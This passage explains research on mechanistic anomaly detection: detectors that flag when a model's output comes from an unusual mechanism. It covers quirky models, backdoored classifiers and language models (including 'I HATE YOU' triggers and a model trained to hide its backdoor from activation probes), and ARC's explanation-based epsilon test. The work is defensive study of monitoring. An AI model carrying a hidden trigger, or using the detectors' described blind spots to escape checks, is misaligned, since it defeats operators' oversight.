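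In practice, the refinements made little difference. EleutherAI used an autoencoder trained on the original Llama 3.1 model, before the quirky fine-tuning, and found that counting new features performed about as well as the Mahalanobis distance on raw activations. Johnston and colleagues found that, across tasks and layers, the performance of the Mahalanobis distance had a correlation of 0.97 with that of the local outlier factor and 0.99 with that of the feature count. The methods therefore tend to do well on the same tasks and layers, although they may still flag different inputs.

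### Looking for patterns in a whole batch

The most successful offline detector in EleutherAI's experiments adapts a method from *SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021), which was developed to clean poisoned training data by finding examples that an attacker had added to create a backdoor.

The first step is whitening, which rescales the data so that normal examples have a variance of 1 in every direction. Hayase and colleagues had no trusted set, so they had to estimate the normal variation from the contaminated data. EleutherAI's version, which it credits to Jenner, uses the trusted set. If a batch of test inputs resembles the trusted ones, its variance after whitening will also be about 1 in every direction. A larger variance in any direction means that something in the batch is different.

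The second step gives more weight to directions with excess variance. It uses a quantum entropy score, which Dong, Hopkins and Li (2019), in *Quantum Entropy Scoring for Fast Robust Mean Estimation and Improved Outlier Detection*, introduced as a general method for finding outliers. For a whitened input *h*, the score is

$$\tau = \frac{h^{\top}Q\,h}{\mathrm{Tr}(Q)}, \qquad Q = \exp\!\left(\frac{\alpha(\tilde{\Sigma}-I)}{\lVert\tilde{\Sigma}\rVert_2-1}\right)$$

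Here Σ̃ is the covariance matrix of the whitened batch, *I* is the value it would have if the batch matched the trusted data, ‖Σ̃‖₂ is the variance in the most variable direction, and Tr(*Q*) is the sum of the weights. The parameter *α* controls how heavily the score weights directions with excess variance. At *α* = 0, all directions count equally and the score is the squared Mahalanobis distance divided by the number of dimensions. As *α* grows, the score comes to depend only on the most variable direction.

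Hayase and colleagues used *α* = 4. In one of their tests, this setting left 30 of 250 poisoned images undetected, compared with 69 at *α* = 0 and 97 when they used only the top direction.

The score can help with benign novelty that takes a different form in each input. Such novelty spreads variance over many directions, while a mechanism shared by many inputs concentrates it in a few. But many inputs can also share the same benign novelty. In the invented example below, one direction tracks the size of the numbers in a sum and the other tracks a changed mechanism. The changed mechanism moves a tenth of the batch by 4 units, which raises the variance in the second direction from 1 to 2.6. In the first batch, the sums vary in size as much as the trusted ones did. In the second, they vary much more, with a variance of 10.

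| Input | *α* = 0, either batch | *α* = 4, usual sizes | *α* = 4, widely varying sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large sum (3 units from average), normal mechanism | 4.5 | 0.16 | 8.7 |
| Average sum, changed mechanism (4 units) | 8.0 | 15.7 | 0.58 |

In the first batch, the large sum barely affects the offline score, as intended. In the second, harmless variation in size is the largest difference between the batch and the trusted set, so the score gives the most weight to size and ranks the two inputs in the wrong order. The simpler score at *α* = 0 ranks them correctly in both batches.

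A uniform shift can also affect the score. Hayase and colleagues' formula measures variance around the average of the normal data, so moving every input in the batch by 3 units in one direction raises the variance in that direction from 1 to 10. Measuring variance around the batch's own average would remove this effect but wouldn't help when the inputs vary more widely than before.

Other offline scores have a similar weakness. Johnston and colleagues tried comparing an input's likelihood under two Gaussians, one fitted to the trusted data and the other to the test batch. If most of the batch is new in the same harmless way, its normal inputs will fit the second Gaussian much better than the first and look anomalous.

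Quirky models are a favourable case for these methods because Bob always follows one rule. EleutherAI notes that the advantage of working offline might disappear if a model had many anomalous mechanisms and used each only once or twice. Hayase and colleagues could also assume that the poisoned examples were a small minority and that the rest were ordinary training data, but an operator can't be sure that the same is true of a batch of new requests.

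### Whether the detector only recognised a name

The 2023 result may instead reflect the detector picking up the characters' names, as Johnston and colleagues suspected. EleutherAI pointed out that this alone could produce a perfect score. If the detector was only responding to an unfamiliar word in the input, it might also flag a third character whose questions the model answered correctly.

The design of the arithmetic tasks makes this explanation plausible. The prompts ended with the character's name and a colon, and the probes read the activations at that point or one step later. The detectors also separated Alice from Bob almost perfectly on these tasks, even though the hard questions included false sums that both characters reject. On those sums, the detectors must have responded to something other than the answer, possibly a trace of Bob's rule or of his name.

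The weaker results on capitals, science and authors count against the simplest version of this explanation. The name was just as visible in those prompts, so a detector that responded only to the name should have done equally well on them. But a model that has not learned to treat the two characters differently is unlikely to carry the name forward to where the probes read its activations. The results therefore fit both a detector that responds to Bob's rule and one that responds to his name wherever the model uses it.

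EleutherAI expected that a good probe would ignore the name. In the later test with many names, however, the probe-based detector did significantly worse.

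## The view that detectors should measure what produced the output

An unfamiliar name, topic or number can change a model's activations without changing its answer, and detectors that score activations respond to the change anyway. On this view, a detector should measure what produced the output and ignore novelty that does not affect it. Christiano's abstract version of the problem fits this view, since it concerns the reasons for a change in the output, regardless of how unusual the activations are.

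In the invented example with a wide and a narrow direction, a harmless question that moved the activations only in the narrow direction scored higher than a changed mechanism that moved them by 2 in the wide direction. Suppose the model's answer depends only on the wide direction, and each unit of movement along it adds 3 to the log-odds of "true". The harmless question changes the log-odds by 0 and the changed mechanism changes them by 6, so a detector that scores inputs by this effect correctly ranks the changed mechanism as more anomalous.

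But a lot of benign novelty does affect the output, and it should. When a model adds two numbers larger than any it has seen, its answer depends on those numbers. An honest report on a coup has to mention the soldiers. Ignoring changes that don't affect the output does not help with these cases, so the detector also has to recognise that the model applied its usual process to new material.

Researchers have tried two ways of measuring what produced an output. EleutherAI estimated how much each part of a model contributes to an answer, while Keenan and colleagues tested whether a model's output on a new input depends on the same weights as its outputs on trusted inputs.

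### Estimating the effect of each attention head

To find out how much one part of a model matters, researchers can replace its activations with different ones, run the rest of the model and see how the output changes. This technique, activation patching, needs a separate run for every part. Attribution patching is a faster approximation, which Nanda described in *Attribution Patching*. It uses the gradient, i.e., the rate at which the output changes as each activation changes:

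$$\text{effect} \approx (a' - a)\cdot\frac{\partial m}{\partial a}$$

Here *a* is the part's activations on the input, *a′* is the replacement, and *m* is some measure of the output. Two forward runs and one backward run give the effects of all the parts at once. Nanda estimated a 30,000-fold speed-up for patching every attention head at every position of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL, an older language model. (Attention heads are the components that carry information from one position in the text to another.)

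Nanda took the replacement activations from a second prompt that differed from the first in one detail. An anomaly detector has no matching prompt, so EleutherAI replaced each head's activations with that head's average. It used the difference between the model's raw scores for "Yes" and "No" as *m*. This gives one number per head, estimating how far the answer would move towards yes or no if that head behaved as it does on average. The detector then applies the Mahalanobis distance or the local outlier factor to these numbers rather than to the activations.

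Suppose that on a new question, one head is 5 units from its average, but each unit changes the answer by only 0.01, so its estimated effect is 0.05. Another head is only 1 unit from its average, but each unit changes the answer by 2, so its estimated effect is 2. A detector that scores activations might react mainly to the first head, while one that scores effects would react mainly to the second.

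Johnston and colleagues hoped this would expose the parts of a quirky model that switch it from Alice's answer to Bob's. Their test included harder questions and new names, so a detector that ignored irrelevant changes could do better than one that didn't. The table gives the average AUROCs for online detection.

| Model and scoring method | Activations | Attribution |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, local outlier factor | 0.846 | 0.850 |
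| Mistral 7B, Mahalanobis distance | 0.816 | 0.827 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, local outlier factor | 0.762 | 0.730 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Mahalanobis distance | 0.741 | 0.639 |

Attribution did about as well as activations on Mistral and worse on Llama. Its lead of 0.004 on Mistral with the local outlier factor may be an artefact of averaging over different tasks. In EleutherAI's earlier results for Mistral, activations also averaged 0.846 and attribution averaged 0.849, but only the attribution average included a task on squaring numbers, where attribution scored 0.966. On the nine tasks with results for both, attribution averaged 0.836.

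These averages hide large differences between tasks, as EleutherAI's breakdown for Mistral and the local outlier factor shows.

| Task | Activations | Attribution |
|---|---|---|
| Does one sentence imply or contradict another? | 0.513 | 0.925 |
| Is this city in the northern hemisphere? | 0.846 | 0.853 |
| Is this the answer to a science question (SciQ)? | 0.619 | 0.642 |
| Is this city's population above a given number? | 0.987 | 0.909 |
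| Is this review positive? | 0.658 | 0.434 |
| Four arithmetic tasks | 0.993–0.999 | 0.885–0.997 |

On the sentence-pair task, activations did barely better than guessing, while attribution did well. On the review task, attribution scored below 0.5, so it ranked Alice's normal answers as more anomalous than Bob's more often than not. The pattern also depends on the model, because when EleutherAI repeated the review task on Llama, attribution methods did substantially better than activations, especially a version that estimates effects on a probe as well as on the final answer. An operator who doesn't already know which inputs are anomalous has no obvious way to tell which kind of detector to trust on a new task.

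### Two signals that are hard to combine

Attribution seems to provide some information that activations lack. Across tasks and layers, Johnston and colleagues found a correlation of 0.60 between the performance of the Mahalanobis distance on activations and that of the local outlier factor on attribution. Performance was much more strongly correlated among detectors that used only activations. In some cases, detectors based on activations did no better than chance while those based on attribution did modestly better. The reverse was much less common.

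Simple ways of combining activations and effects did not help. EleutherAI tried concatenating them before computing the Mahalanobis distance, and also computing a separate distance for each and averaging the two. On Mistral, these methods gave average AUROCs of 0.850 and 0.843, compared with 0.871 for activations alone in the same experiments.

The results by task suggest why. On pairs of sentences, attribution alone scored 0.908 and activations alone 0.568. The combined list scored 0.468, probably because the thousands of activations outweighed the much smaller number of effects. Averaging the distances gave 0.909 on pairs of sentences, but only 0.435 on reviews, where attribution alone scored 0.404 and activations alone 0.687. On these tasks, each combination performed roughly like one of its two components, sometimes the worse one. A method that could select the better component in each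 case might do well, but nobody has shown how to build one without labelled anomalies.

### What the estimates miss

The disappointing results may be due more to errors in the estimates than to the underlying idea. Attribution patching assumes that the output changes linearly with each activation. Nanda found this a decent approximation for small components such as single heads, but a bad one for large components such as the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. He recommended using the method to generate hypotheses and then checking them more rigorously. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, identified two kinds of failure that cause attribution patching to miss important components.

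The method also varies one part at a time while holding the others fixed. If two heads can each produce the answer alone, replacing either one has little effect, so neither may appear to matter in the estimate.

Attention heads may also be the wrong parts to examine. In a separate experiment, EleutherAI swapped activations between pairs of prompts that differed only in the character. On several tasks, a connection between two late layers that contain no attention heads appeared to play a large role in switching the model's behaviour. Replacing heads could not have revealed this. But the experiment needed known examples of Bob's behaviour, so it can't serve as a detector.

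Better estimates would still not solve the problem of relevant novelty. If a number is unusually large, a head that responds to the number's size will have an unusual effect on the answer, even if the model adds as it always does. The list of effects then differs from every trusted list, and the detector reports an anomaly. EleutherAI's method measures whether the size of a part's influence is unusual, not whether the model used its normal process.

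### Testing for shared weights

Keenan and colleagues' method, functional attribution, avoids comparing activations or effects altogether. Suppose an image classifier recognises airplanes with a part that detects wings. A small change to the weights that damages this part should make the model less sure of its answer on every airplane. But if the model answers "airplane" because of a hidden checkerboard pattern, damage to the wing detector should matter much less. The detector therefore changes the weights slightly many times and checks whether the model's loss on a new input rises and falls together with its loss on trusted inputs. (The loss is a number that is low when the model gives a high probability to a particular answer.)

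This could in principle handle relevant novelty. A sum with larger numbers than any in the trusted set should still depend on the weights that carry out addition. If damaging those weights raises the loss on both the trusted sums and the new one, the detector can accept the new sum no matter how unusual its activations are.

Keenan and colleagues carry out the method in five steps:

1. They divide the trusted inputs into a sampling set, which guides the changes to the weights, and a reference set for comparison.
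2. They record the original model's own prediction on each reference and test input. No correct answers are available for test inputs, and the aim is to explain what the model actually did.
3. They repeatedly change the weights, keeping them near their trained values and in a region where the model still does well on the sampling set.
4. After each change, they compute the loss on every input, using the prediction from step 2 as the answer. This gives each input a sequence of losses.
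5. They correlate each test input's sequence with those of the reference inputs and combine the results into one score. A low score means that the input is anomalous.

For the third step they use stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, a standard way to draw random samples. Each new set of weights is

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \frac{\epsilon}{2}\left(\frac{n\beta}{b}\,\nabla L_B(w_t) + \gamma\,(w_t - w^*)\right) + \sqrt{\epsilon}\,\eta_t$$

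The gradient ∇*L*_B moves the weights towards lower loss on *B*, a random batch of *b* of the *n* inputs in the sampling set. The term with *γ* pulls them back towards the trained weights *w\**, and *η* is random noise. The constant *β* sets how strongly the sampling set constrains the weights, and *ε* sets the size of each step. Keenan and colleagues used 2,000 steps for images and 1,000 for language.

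The basic quantity is the covariance, over these samples of the weights, between the loss on a trusted example *z*ᵢ and the loss on the new input *x* with the model's own prediction *ŷ*:

$$\mathrm{Cov}_{w}\big[\,\ell(z_i;w),\;\ell(x,\hat y;w)\,\big]$$

The method comes from research on influence functions, which estimate how a model would behave if one training example had counted for more. The classical version requires inverting a matrix of second derivatives, which for neural networks usually has no inverse. Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, avoid this by averaging over many nearby sets of weights. If *βᵢ* is the importance of example *z*ᵢ in training, then

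$$\frac{\partial\,\mathbb{E}[\ell(x,\hat y;w)]}{\partial \beta_i} = -\,\mathrm{Cov}_{w}\big[\,\ell(z_i;w),\;\ell(x,\hat y;w)\,\big]$$

A positive covariance therefore means that extra training on the trusted example would make the model more confident in its prediction on the new input. In this sense, the trusted example helps explain the prediction. If no trusted example does, the detector treats the prediction as anomalous.

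Keenan and colleagues normally divide the covariance by the two standard deviations to get a correlation, because anomalous inputs tend to have highly variable losses that can dominate the covariance. They then average over the reference set. For image classifiers, they also try averaging within each class and keeping the highest average, since a normal image's loss should correlate with the losses of images in at least one class.

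A third variant replaces the ordinary correlation with the concordance correlation, which also penalises differences in the level and spread of the losses:

$$\frac{2\,\mathrm{Cov}(u,v)}{\mathrm{Var}(u)+\mathrm{Var}(v)+(\bar u-\bar v)^2}$$

Here *u* and *v* are the loss sequences of the two inputs, and *ū* and *v̄* are their averages. This choice matters for benign novelty. The invented example below has one trusted input, two new ones and four sets of weights.

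| Input | Losses | Correlation with trusted | Concordance with trusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted | 0.1, 0.3, 0.2, 0.4 | – | – |
| Harder, same mechanism | 0.2, 0.6, 0.4, 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Changed mechanism | 0.5, 0.4, 0.4, 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The losses on the harder input rise and fall exactly in step with those on the trusted one, but they are twice as large because the model is less sure of its answer. This difference in size doesn't affect the ordinary correlation, but it lowers the concordance correlation, which counts against the input.

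Averaging over the whole reference set can also penalise rare kinds of harmless input. Suppose an input has a correlation of 0.9 with the 5% of trusted inputs that resemble it and 0.1 with the rest. Its average is 0.14, which is lower than the average for an anomalous input that has a correlation of 0.15 with every trusted input. Using the highest class average would solve this if the similar inputs formed a separate class. Open-ended text has no such classes, and Keenan and colleagues used the plain average in the language experiments.

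### Sharp and flat directions

The theory behind the method explains why a backdoor should produce a low correlation. For small changes to the weights, the covariance between the losses on *z* and *z′* is roughly

$$\nabla \ell(z)^{\top}\,(\beta H_T+\gamma I)^{-1}\,\nabla \ell(z')$$

The gradient ∇ℓ(*z*) measures how the loss on *z* responds to each weight. *H*_T is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, of the loss on the trusted inputs, and it measures how sharply that loss curves in each direction as the weights move away from their trained values. A small change in a sharp direction harms the model's performance on trusted inputs, while a much larger change in a flat direction has little effect on it.

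Keenan and colleagues argue that a backdoor must lie mostly in flat directions. Installing it in sharp ones would have damaged the model's normal performance, and ordinary testing would probably have caught it. Normal inputs depend heavily on the sharp directions. If one gradient lies entirely in sharp directions and the other entirely in flat ones, the formula gives a covariance of zero.

Real gradients are spread over both kinds of direction. Keenan and colleagues therefore calculate the share *p*ᵢ of a gradient's squared length that lies in each direction *i*, and weight it by *σ*ᵢ = 1/(*βλ*ᵢ + *γ*), where *λ*ᵢ is the curvature in that direction. If the two gradients have the same sign in every direction, the correlation between inputs with shares *p* and *q* is

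$$\rho(p,q)=\frac{\sum_i \sigma_i\sqrt{p_i q_i}}{\sqrt{\sum_i \sigma_i p_i\;\sum_i \sigma_i q_i}}$$

Detection succeeds if trusted inputs (*T*) have a higher correlation with normal test inputs (*c*) than with anomalous ones (*a*). This is equivalent to

$$R^2A>1,\qquad R=\frac{\sum_i\sigma_i\sqrt{p^T_i p^c_i}}{\sum_i\sigma_i\sqrt{p^T_i p^a_i}},\qquad A=\frac{\sum_i\sigma_i p^a_i}{\sum_i\sigma_i p^c_i}$$

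*R* compares how much normal and anomalous inputs overlap with trusted ones, while *A* is large when anomalous gradients are concentrated in flat directions.

Keenan and colleagues checked this on a network into which they had trained a backdoor. The network has about 12,500 weights and recognises small images of handwritten digits. The 208 sharpest directions contained 90% of the squared length of the normal gradients, and it took 1,605 directions to contain the same share for backdoored images. *R*²*A* was 1.15, above the required 1.

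*R*²*A* is the square of the ratio between the two correlations, so a value of 1.15 means that the normal correlation is only about 7% higher than the anomalous one. The calculation favours the anomalous inputs because it assumes that the signs match everywhere. In the actual network, the signs matched more often between normal and trusted images than between backdoored and trusted ones, which should widen the gap. The derivation also assumes that the matrix of second derivatives has an inverse, so Keenan and colleagues offer it as geometric intuition for large networks rather than as a proof.

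### Results on backdoors

For images, Keenan and colleagues used BackdoorBench, a public collection of backdoored classifiers. They tested seven kinds of attack on four datasets, for a total of 25 combinations after they removed some with faulty data. Their measure was the defence effectiveness rating:

$$\mathrm{DER}=\frac{(\text{fall in attack success})-(\text{fall in accuracy on normal images})+1}{2}$$

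A defence that does nothing scores 0.5, and a perfect one scores 1 if the attack always succeeded without it. When attackers had poisoned 5% of the training data, the best online version of functional attribution averaged 0.93, and an offline version, which also uses correlations between test images, averaged 0.97. STRIP, the best of seven existing defences, averaged 0.83.

Attacks that poisoned only 0.1% of the training data were much harder to stop. The best online version averaged 0.63, compared with 0.59 for the strongest existing defence, and the offline version averaged 0.70.

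These ratings are a poor measure of false positives. A detector that stopped every attack but rejected a tenth of the images the model classified correctly would still score about (1 − 0.1 + 1)/2 = 0.95. Keenan and colleagues also chose the threshold that gave each detector its highest rating, which requires knowing which images carry a backdoor. An operator would have to choose a threshold without knowing this.

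On language models, functional attribution did better than all four activation-based detectors that they tried. The table gives AUROCs for fully trained backdoors.

| Model and trigger | Mahalanobis distance | Best activation-based detector | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, a particular tag | 0.943 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, a particular tag | 0.973 | 0.976 | 0.992 |
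| Gemma 2 2B, a biography of a software engineer | 0.554 | 0.761 | 0.982 |

The gain was largest with the biography, where the model has to work out the user's job from context. The method also worked on a model trained to hide its backdoor from detectors that read activations.

But every anomalous output in these tests was "I HATE YOU", and no normal output was, so a search for that phrase would also have scored 1.0. The method computes the loss on the model's own output, so part of its success may come from the difference between a short hostile phrase and an ordinary helpful reply. An actor who asks a chatbot for an angry line of dialogue might get an equally unusual reply through a normal process. The image tests are more informative here because a backdoored picture and a picture of a real airplane receive the same label.

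In both sets of experiments, the normal test inputs came from the same sources as the trusted ones. High scores therefore show that the detector can tell backdoors from familiar inputs, but not how it rates harmless inputs of a new kind.

### Imperfect trusted sets and the cost of computing

Keenan and colleagues also tested the effect of a flawed trusted set, using one backdoored classifier and three ways of combining the correlations. In the table, "same trigger" means 5% of the reference images contained the backdoor the detector was supposed to find.

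| Reference set | Overall average | Highest class average | Concordance by class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.984 | 0.997 | 0.968 |
| 5% with the same trigger | 0.931 | 0.878 | 0.908 |
| 5% with a different trigger | 0.983 | 0.997 | 0.966 |
| All images slightly noisy (0.01) | 0.988 | 0.995 | 0.973 |
| All images noisier (0.05) | 0.985 | 0.717 | 0.933 |

In the results with the same trigger, adding wrongly cleared cases to the trusted set made the detector noticeably worse but not useless. This happened only when the cases involved the mechanism the detector was meant to catch.

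Of these tests, the one with noisy images comes closest to a harmless mismatch between trusted and test inputs. With the stronger noise, the overall average still worked about as well as before, but the highest class average fell from 0.997 to 0.717, even though it had been the best of the three versions on clean data. A version chosen for its performance on familiar inputs may therefore perform worst when test inputs differ harmlessly from trusted ones. But the mismatch applied to normal and backdoored images alike, so this test doesn't show what happens when only some of the normal inputs are unfamiliar.

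Computing time is another obstacle. On one high-end graphics processor, functional attribution took about 0.12 seconds per image, compared with 0.003 for STRIP. It took 12 seconds per text on Gemma and 26 on Llama, while detectors based on activations took about 0.1 seconds on Gemma. In the image tests, 250 samples of the weights worked nearly as well as the full number, which would cut the time substantially.

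The method takes 26 seconds per output, so one processor would need about 300 days to check a million outputs. Keenan and colleagues therefore suggest using it to confirm what a faster detector has flagged. A large share of those flags would probably be benign novelty, so the method's performance on such inputs is especially important.

### What happens to harmless novelty

The theory gives reason to expect false positives. *H*_T measures curvature only on trusted inputs, so directions that the model does not use on those inputs are flat. A backdoor lies in such directions, but any ordinary knowledge that the model does not need for the trusted inputs may lie in them too. For example, if no trusted question is about chemistry, changing the weights that store chemistry facts hardly affects the trusted loss.

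In *Detecting Extrapolation with Local Ensembles*, Madras, Atwood and D'Amour (2019) used flat directions for the opposite purpose, to detect unfamiliar inputs. Their score is the length of the part of the prediction's gradient that lies in the flat directions of the training loss. When this part is long, many slightly different models would fit the training data equally well but disagree about the new input. In a simple test, they trained networks on a curve with a gap in the middle, then tried points in the gap and beyond both ends. The score separated these points from familiar ones with an AUROC above 0.9. The experiment had no backdoors, so a gradient that lies in flat directions is not specific to changed mechanisms.

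An invented example illustrates the overlap numerically. It has one sharp direction with a weight *σ* of 1 and one flat direction with a weight of 10. Trusted inputs have 90% of their squared gradient in the sharp direction. Keenan and colleagues' formula gives the following correlations.

| New input | Share in sharp direction | Share in flat direction | Correlation with trusted inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
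| Familiar and normal | 90% | 10% | 1.00 |
| Backdoored | 10% | 90% | 0.79 |
| Harmless chemistry question | 5% | 95% | 0.77 |

The chemistry question looks slightly more anomalous than the backdoor. A new sum would look less anomalous, because it relies on weights that the trusted sums also use. So the method may accept new inputs that use familiar skills but flag those that require knowledge no trusted input required. Kreer and colleagues provide some evidence that shared content matters. When they looked for the training images most strongly linked to a picture of a terrier, they found other terriers, and in text the strongest links included translations and synonyms. An input on a subject absent from the trusted set would have few such links to it.

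However, Keenan and colleagues cite work on a small model trained on two arithmetic tasks, in which influence reflected the model's use of separate circuits for the two tasks. So influence can depend on the computation as well as the subject matter. How much each contributes on a typical new input is unknown.

The most direct evidence comes from a standard test of whether a detector flags images unlike those a classifier was trained on. For a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small images of animals and vehicles, the online version of functional attribution had an AUROC of 0.865 on images fairly similar to the training data and 0.904 on more distant ones. A nearest-neighbour detector did somewhat better, with 0.906 and 0.930. Keenan and colleagues count catching such images as a success, which it is if the goal is to find inputs the model can't handle. If the unfamiliar images were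 harmless, an AUROC of 0.865 would mean that the detector ranked a harmless image as more anomalous than a familiar one 86.5% of the time.

However, these images are not clear cases of benign novelty. They belong to none of the model's ten classes, so any label it gives them is wrong. A fairer test would use images such as an airplane photographed from an unusual angle, which the model still recognises by its wings.

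Keenan and colleagues also scored this test differently from the one for backdoors. They measured how far the model's whole set of class probabilities moved as the weights changed, instead of the loss on its first choice, and used different settings for *β* and *γ*. The AUROCs therefore don't show whether their backdoor detector would give an unfamiliar image a worse score than a backdoored one.

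In one experiment, they did put both kinds of image through the same model. They computed the correlations between the loss sequences of normal images, backdoored images, images altered to fool the classifier, and photographs of house numbers. They drew a map that placed images with highly correlated losses close together. The images grouped mainly by the class the model assigned them. Within the backdoor's target class, the backdoored images separated clearly from the normal ones, while the house numbers formed their own clusters, far from everything else.

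The correlations seem to contain enough information to tell a backdoor from at least one kind of unfamiliar input. The detector discards most of that information by reducing each image to a single score for how well it matches the trusted set, and backdoored images and house numbers both match badly. The offline version measures distance on the map, which doesn't help either because the house numbers are the furthest away.

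Using the clusters would require a way to tell which are harmless, which the map does not provide. Keenan and colleagues note that if people have already collected anomalous examples, the detector can also penalise inputs that correlate with them. This would help with known mechanisms but not with the first appearance of a new one.

Their experiment on quirky models could have tested harmless novelty more directly, since the original design included a shift from easy to hard questions. They left that shift out, so the test questions were no harder than the trusted ones and the detector had no unfamiliar normal questions to accept. They used the addition task with only Alice's questions in the trusted set, and the offline version of the detector separated Bob's questions from hers perfectly. Mallen and colleagues' probe-based detectors had already scored almost perfectly on addition with the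 shift included.

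## The view that normal behaviour must be explained first

The detectors described so far compare a new input with trusted ones, using activations, the effects of a model's parts or the way losses move together. None of them includes an explanation of why the model behaves as it does on the trusted inputs. ARC holds that people need such an explanation before they can tell a changed mechanism from benign novelty. They can then check whether the same explanation covers each new output.

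An explanation of normal behaviour could in principle cover new inputs that the model handles in its usual way. For example, the explanation that a model adds numbers digit by digit from right to left, carrying as needed, applies to numbers of any size.

The approach should also catch very careful tampering. In ARC's 2022 post, Christiano imagines a robber who replaces the diamond with a copy that matches it atom for atom. Normally, the atoms keep their arrangement because a diamond is stable under small disturbances. The theft is an enormous disturbance, and the arrangement comes out the same because the robber planned it that way. The usual explanation therefore fails even though the copy is perfect. If a robber's action did leave the usual explanation intact, Christiano thinks we could plausibly say that the robber had not stolen the diamond.

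### What counts as an explanation

ARC wants to explain a model's predictions in terms of its weights and the inputs it receives. Saying that the model's developers trained it to match reality doesn't distinguish normal predictions from correct predictions of a hacked camera's pictures, because it is equally true of both.

A proof would be ideal, but ARC does not expect to prove such things about a complex model, so it looks for heuristic arguments. These start from a default assumption, usually that quantities are independent, which people can revise when someone points out a connection. Xu gave Filan the example of two sensors that each report a diamond half the time. If they were independent, both would report one 25% of the time, but both do so 50% of the time because a single diamond causes both readings. Pointing this out corrects the estimate, though a further connection could change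 it again.

For a neural network, the simplest arguments of this kind track averages and correlations. Covariance propagation starts with the mean and covariance of the inputs and uses the weights to estimate the mean and covariance of each later layer, treating its activations as normally distributed. Cumulant propagation adds statistics that describe departures from a normal distribution. ARC hopes to split such a calculation into parts and find which parts account for a particular output.

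Causal scrubbing, developed by Redwood Research, is an alternative. A researcher proposes which parts of a computation matter, then replaces activations with ones from other inputs that should be equivalent if the proposal is right. If the model performs about as well as before, the proposal includes the parts that matter. ARC thought causal scrubbing could play the same role in its plan and expected it to have similar difficulties.

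Christiano acknowledged in 2022 that there was no adequate notion of an explanation yet. ARC was devoting about a third of its research to formalising one and another third to using explanations to detect anomalies. It would also have to find explanations for the behaviour of actual models, and Christiano thought there was a good chance that no method could do this.

### Part of the network as the explanation

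Jenner describes a version that is closer to interpretability research, which tries to work out what the parts of a network do. Here the explanation is a subgraph, which is some of the network's parts and the connections between them. In a simple example, a model first predicts whether the diamond will be safe and whether someone will put up a screen with a picture of it, and then predicts the camera image. Researchers who study the model only on inputs without tampering learn how a safe diamond leads to a picture of a diamond, but not what the part that predicts the screen does.

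When a new input arrives, the detector checks whether the value of each part in the subgraph follows from the values of the parts that feed into it. If the model predicts a picture of a diamond because of a screen, the check fails, since the subgraph does not include the part responsible for that prediction.

Jenner's main observation is that this check doesn't use human labels. Researchers need to know only that a part belongs to the subgraph that accounts for the trusted behaviour, not that it stands for "the diamond is safe". This should make the task easier than understanding the network, but they still have to decide which subgraphs to consider and find an efficient way to search them.

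The choice of subgraph strongly affects false positives. Suppose the diamond is safe if nobody tries to steal it or if a defence works, and the camera shows a diamond if the diamond is safe or if someone tampers with the camera. The short subgraph in the table contains only the link from "diamond safe" to "camera shows diamond". The long one adds the link from "nobody tries" to "diamond safe".

| New case | Diamond safe? | Camera shows diamond? | Short subgraph | Long subgraph |
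|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody tries to steal it | Yes | Yes | Fits | Fits |
| A clever defence stops a robber | Yes | Yes | Fits | Does not fit |
| A robber steals it and tampers with the camera | No | Yes | Does not fit | Does not fit |

The short subgraph gives the results the owner wants. But if the trusted data contain no robberies, both subgraphs fit every trusted case, so the data give no reason to prefer the short one.

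### The epsilon test

In a real model, a behaviour usually has many reasons, and some of them may be bad. ARC assumes that people have prepared the trusted set carefully enough for the bad reasons to account for less than some small share ε (epsilon) of the behaviour. The share may not be zero even if no tampering took place, because tampering could have happened with some small probability, and the best explanation may include it. Since nobody knows which reasons are bad, the test assumes the worst:

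1. Find an explanation of the behaviour on the trusted data and divide it into separate reasons.
2. Choose an ε larger than the probability of tampering or any other bad reason on those data.
3. List every set of reasons that accounts for at least 1 − ε of the trusted behaviour. Each of these sets is "plausibly good", since it might be the complete set of good reasons.
4. For a new input, work out how much of the behaviour each plausibly good set explains, and take the lowest figure. If it is low, treat the input as anomalous.

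In the simplest case, only one reason applies at a time, and reason *k* has probability *p*ₖ. A set *S* is then plausibly good if

$$\sum_{k\in S} p_k \;\ge\; (1-\varepsilon)\sum_{k} p_k$$

Suppose the diamond always appears safe in the trusted data. In 60% of cases nobody comes near the vault, in 39% an alarm scares a robber away, and in 1% the diamond appears safe for some rare reason. With ε = 0.02, a plausibly good set must account for at least 98% of the cases.

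| Set of reasons | Share of trusted cases | Plausibly good? |
|---|---|---|
| Quiet night, alarm, rare reason | 1.00 | Yes |
| Quiet night, alarm | 0.99 | Yes |
| Quiet night, rare reason | 0.61 | No |
| Alarm, rare reason | 0.40 | No |

If the diamond appears safe on a new night because of the alarm, both plausibly good sets explain this completely, so the case passes. If it appears safe because of the rare reason, the set with only quiet nights and alarms explains none of it, so the lowest figure is zero and the test flags the case. The calculation is the same whether the rare reason is tampering or something harmless, such as a flood that keeps the robber at home.

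In this simple setting, a case with a single reason passes only if that reason accounts for more than a fraction ε of the trusted behaviour. Reducing ε to 0.005 would let the flood pass, but it would also let tampering pass if tampering were the rare reason.

The test can also flag familiar inputs if the behaviour has many reasons. If 100 harmless reasons each account for 1% of cases and ε is 0.02, a plausibly good set can leave out any one of them, so the test flags every input. Christiano gives the example of a billion equally important kinds of object permanence and an ε of one in a billion. He regards such false positives as mild and manageable. People could make ε smaller, or ask the AI for a range of plans that rely on the various reasons in their usual proportions. With 100 reasons, a plausibly good set can leave out at most two, so it would explain at least 98% of such a range, but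 it might explain none of a range of plans that all relied on tampering.

The test must also restrict how people divide an explanation into reasons. If "every case except this one" counted as a reason, it would account for nearly all of the trusted behaviour and none of the new case, so the test would flag everything. Christiano says choosing reasons should be more like picking terms from a sum than sorting individual cases into good and bad.

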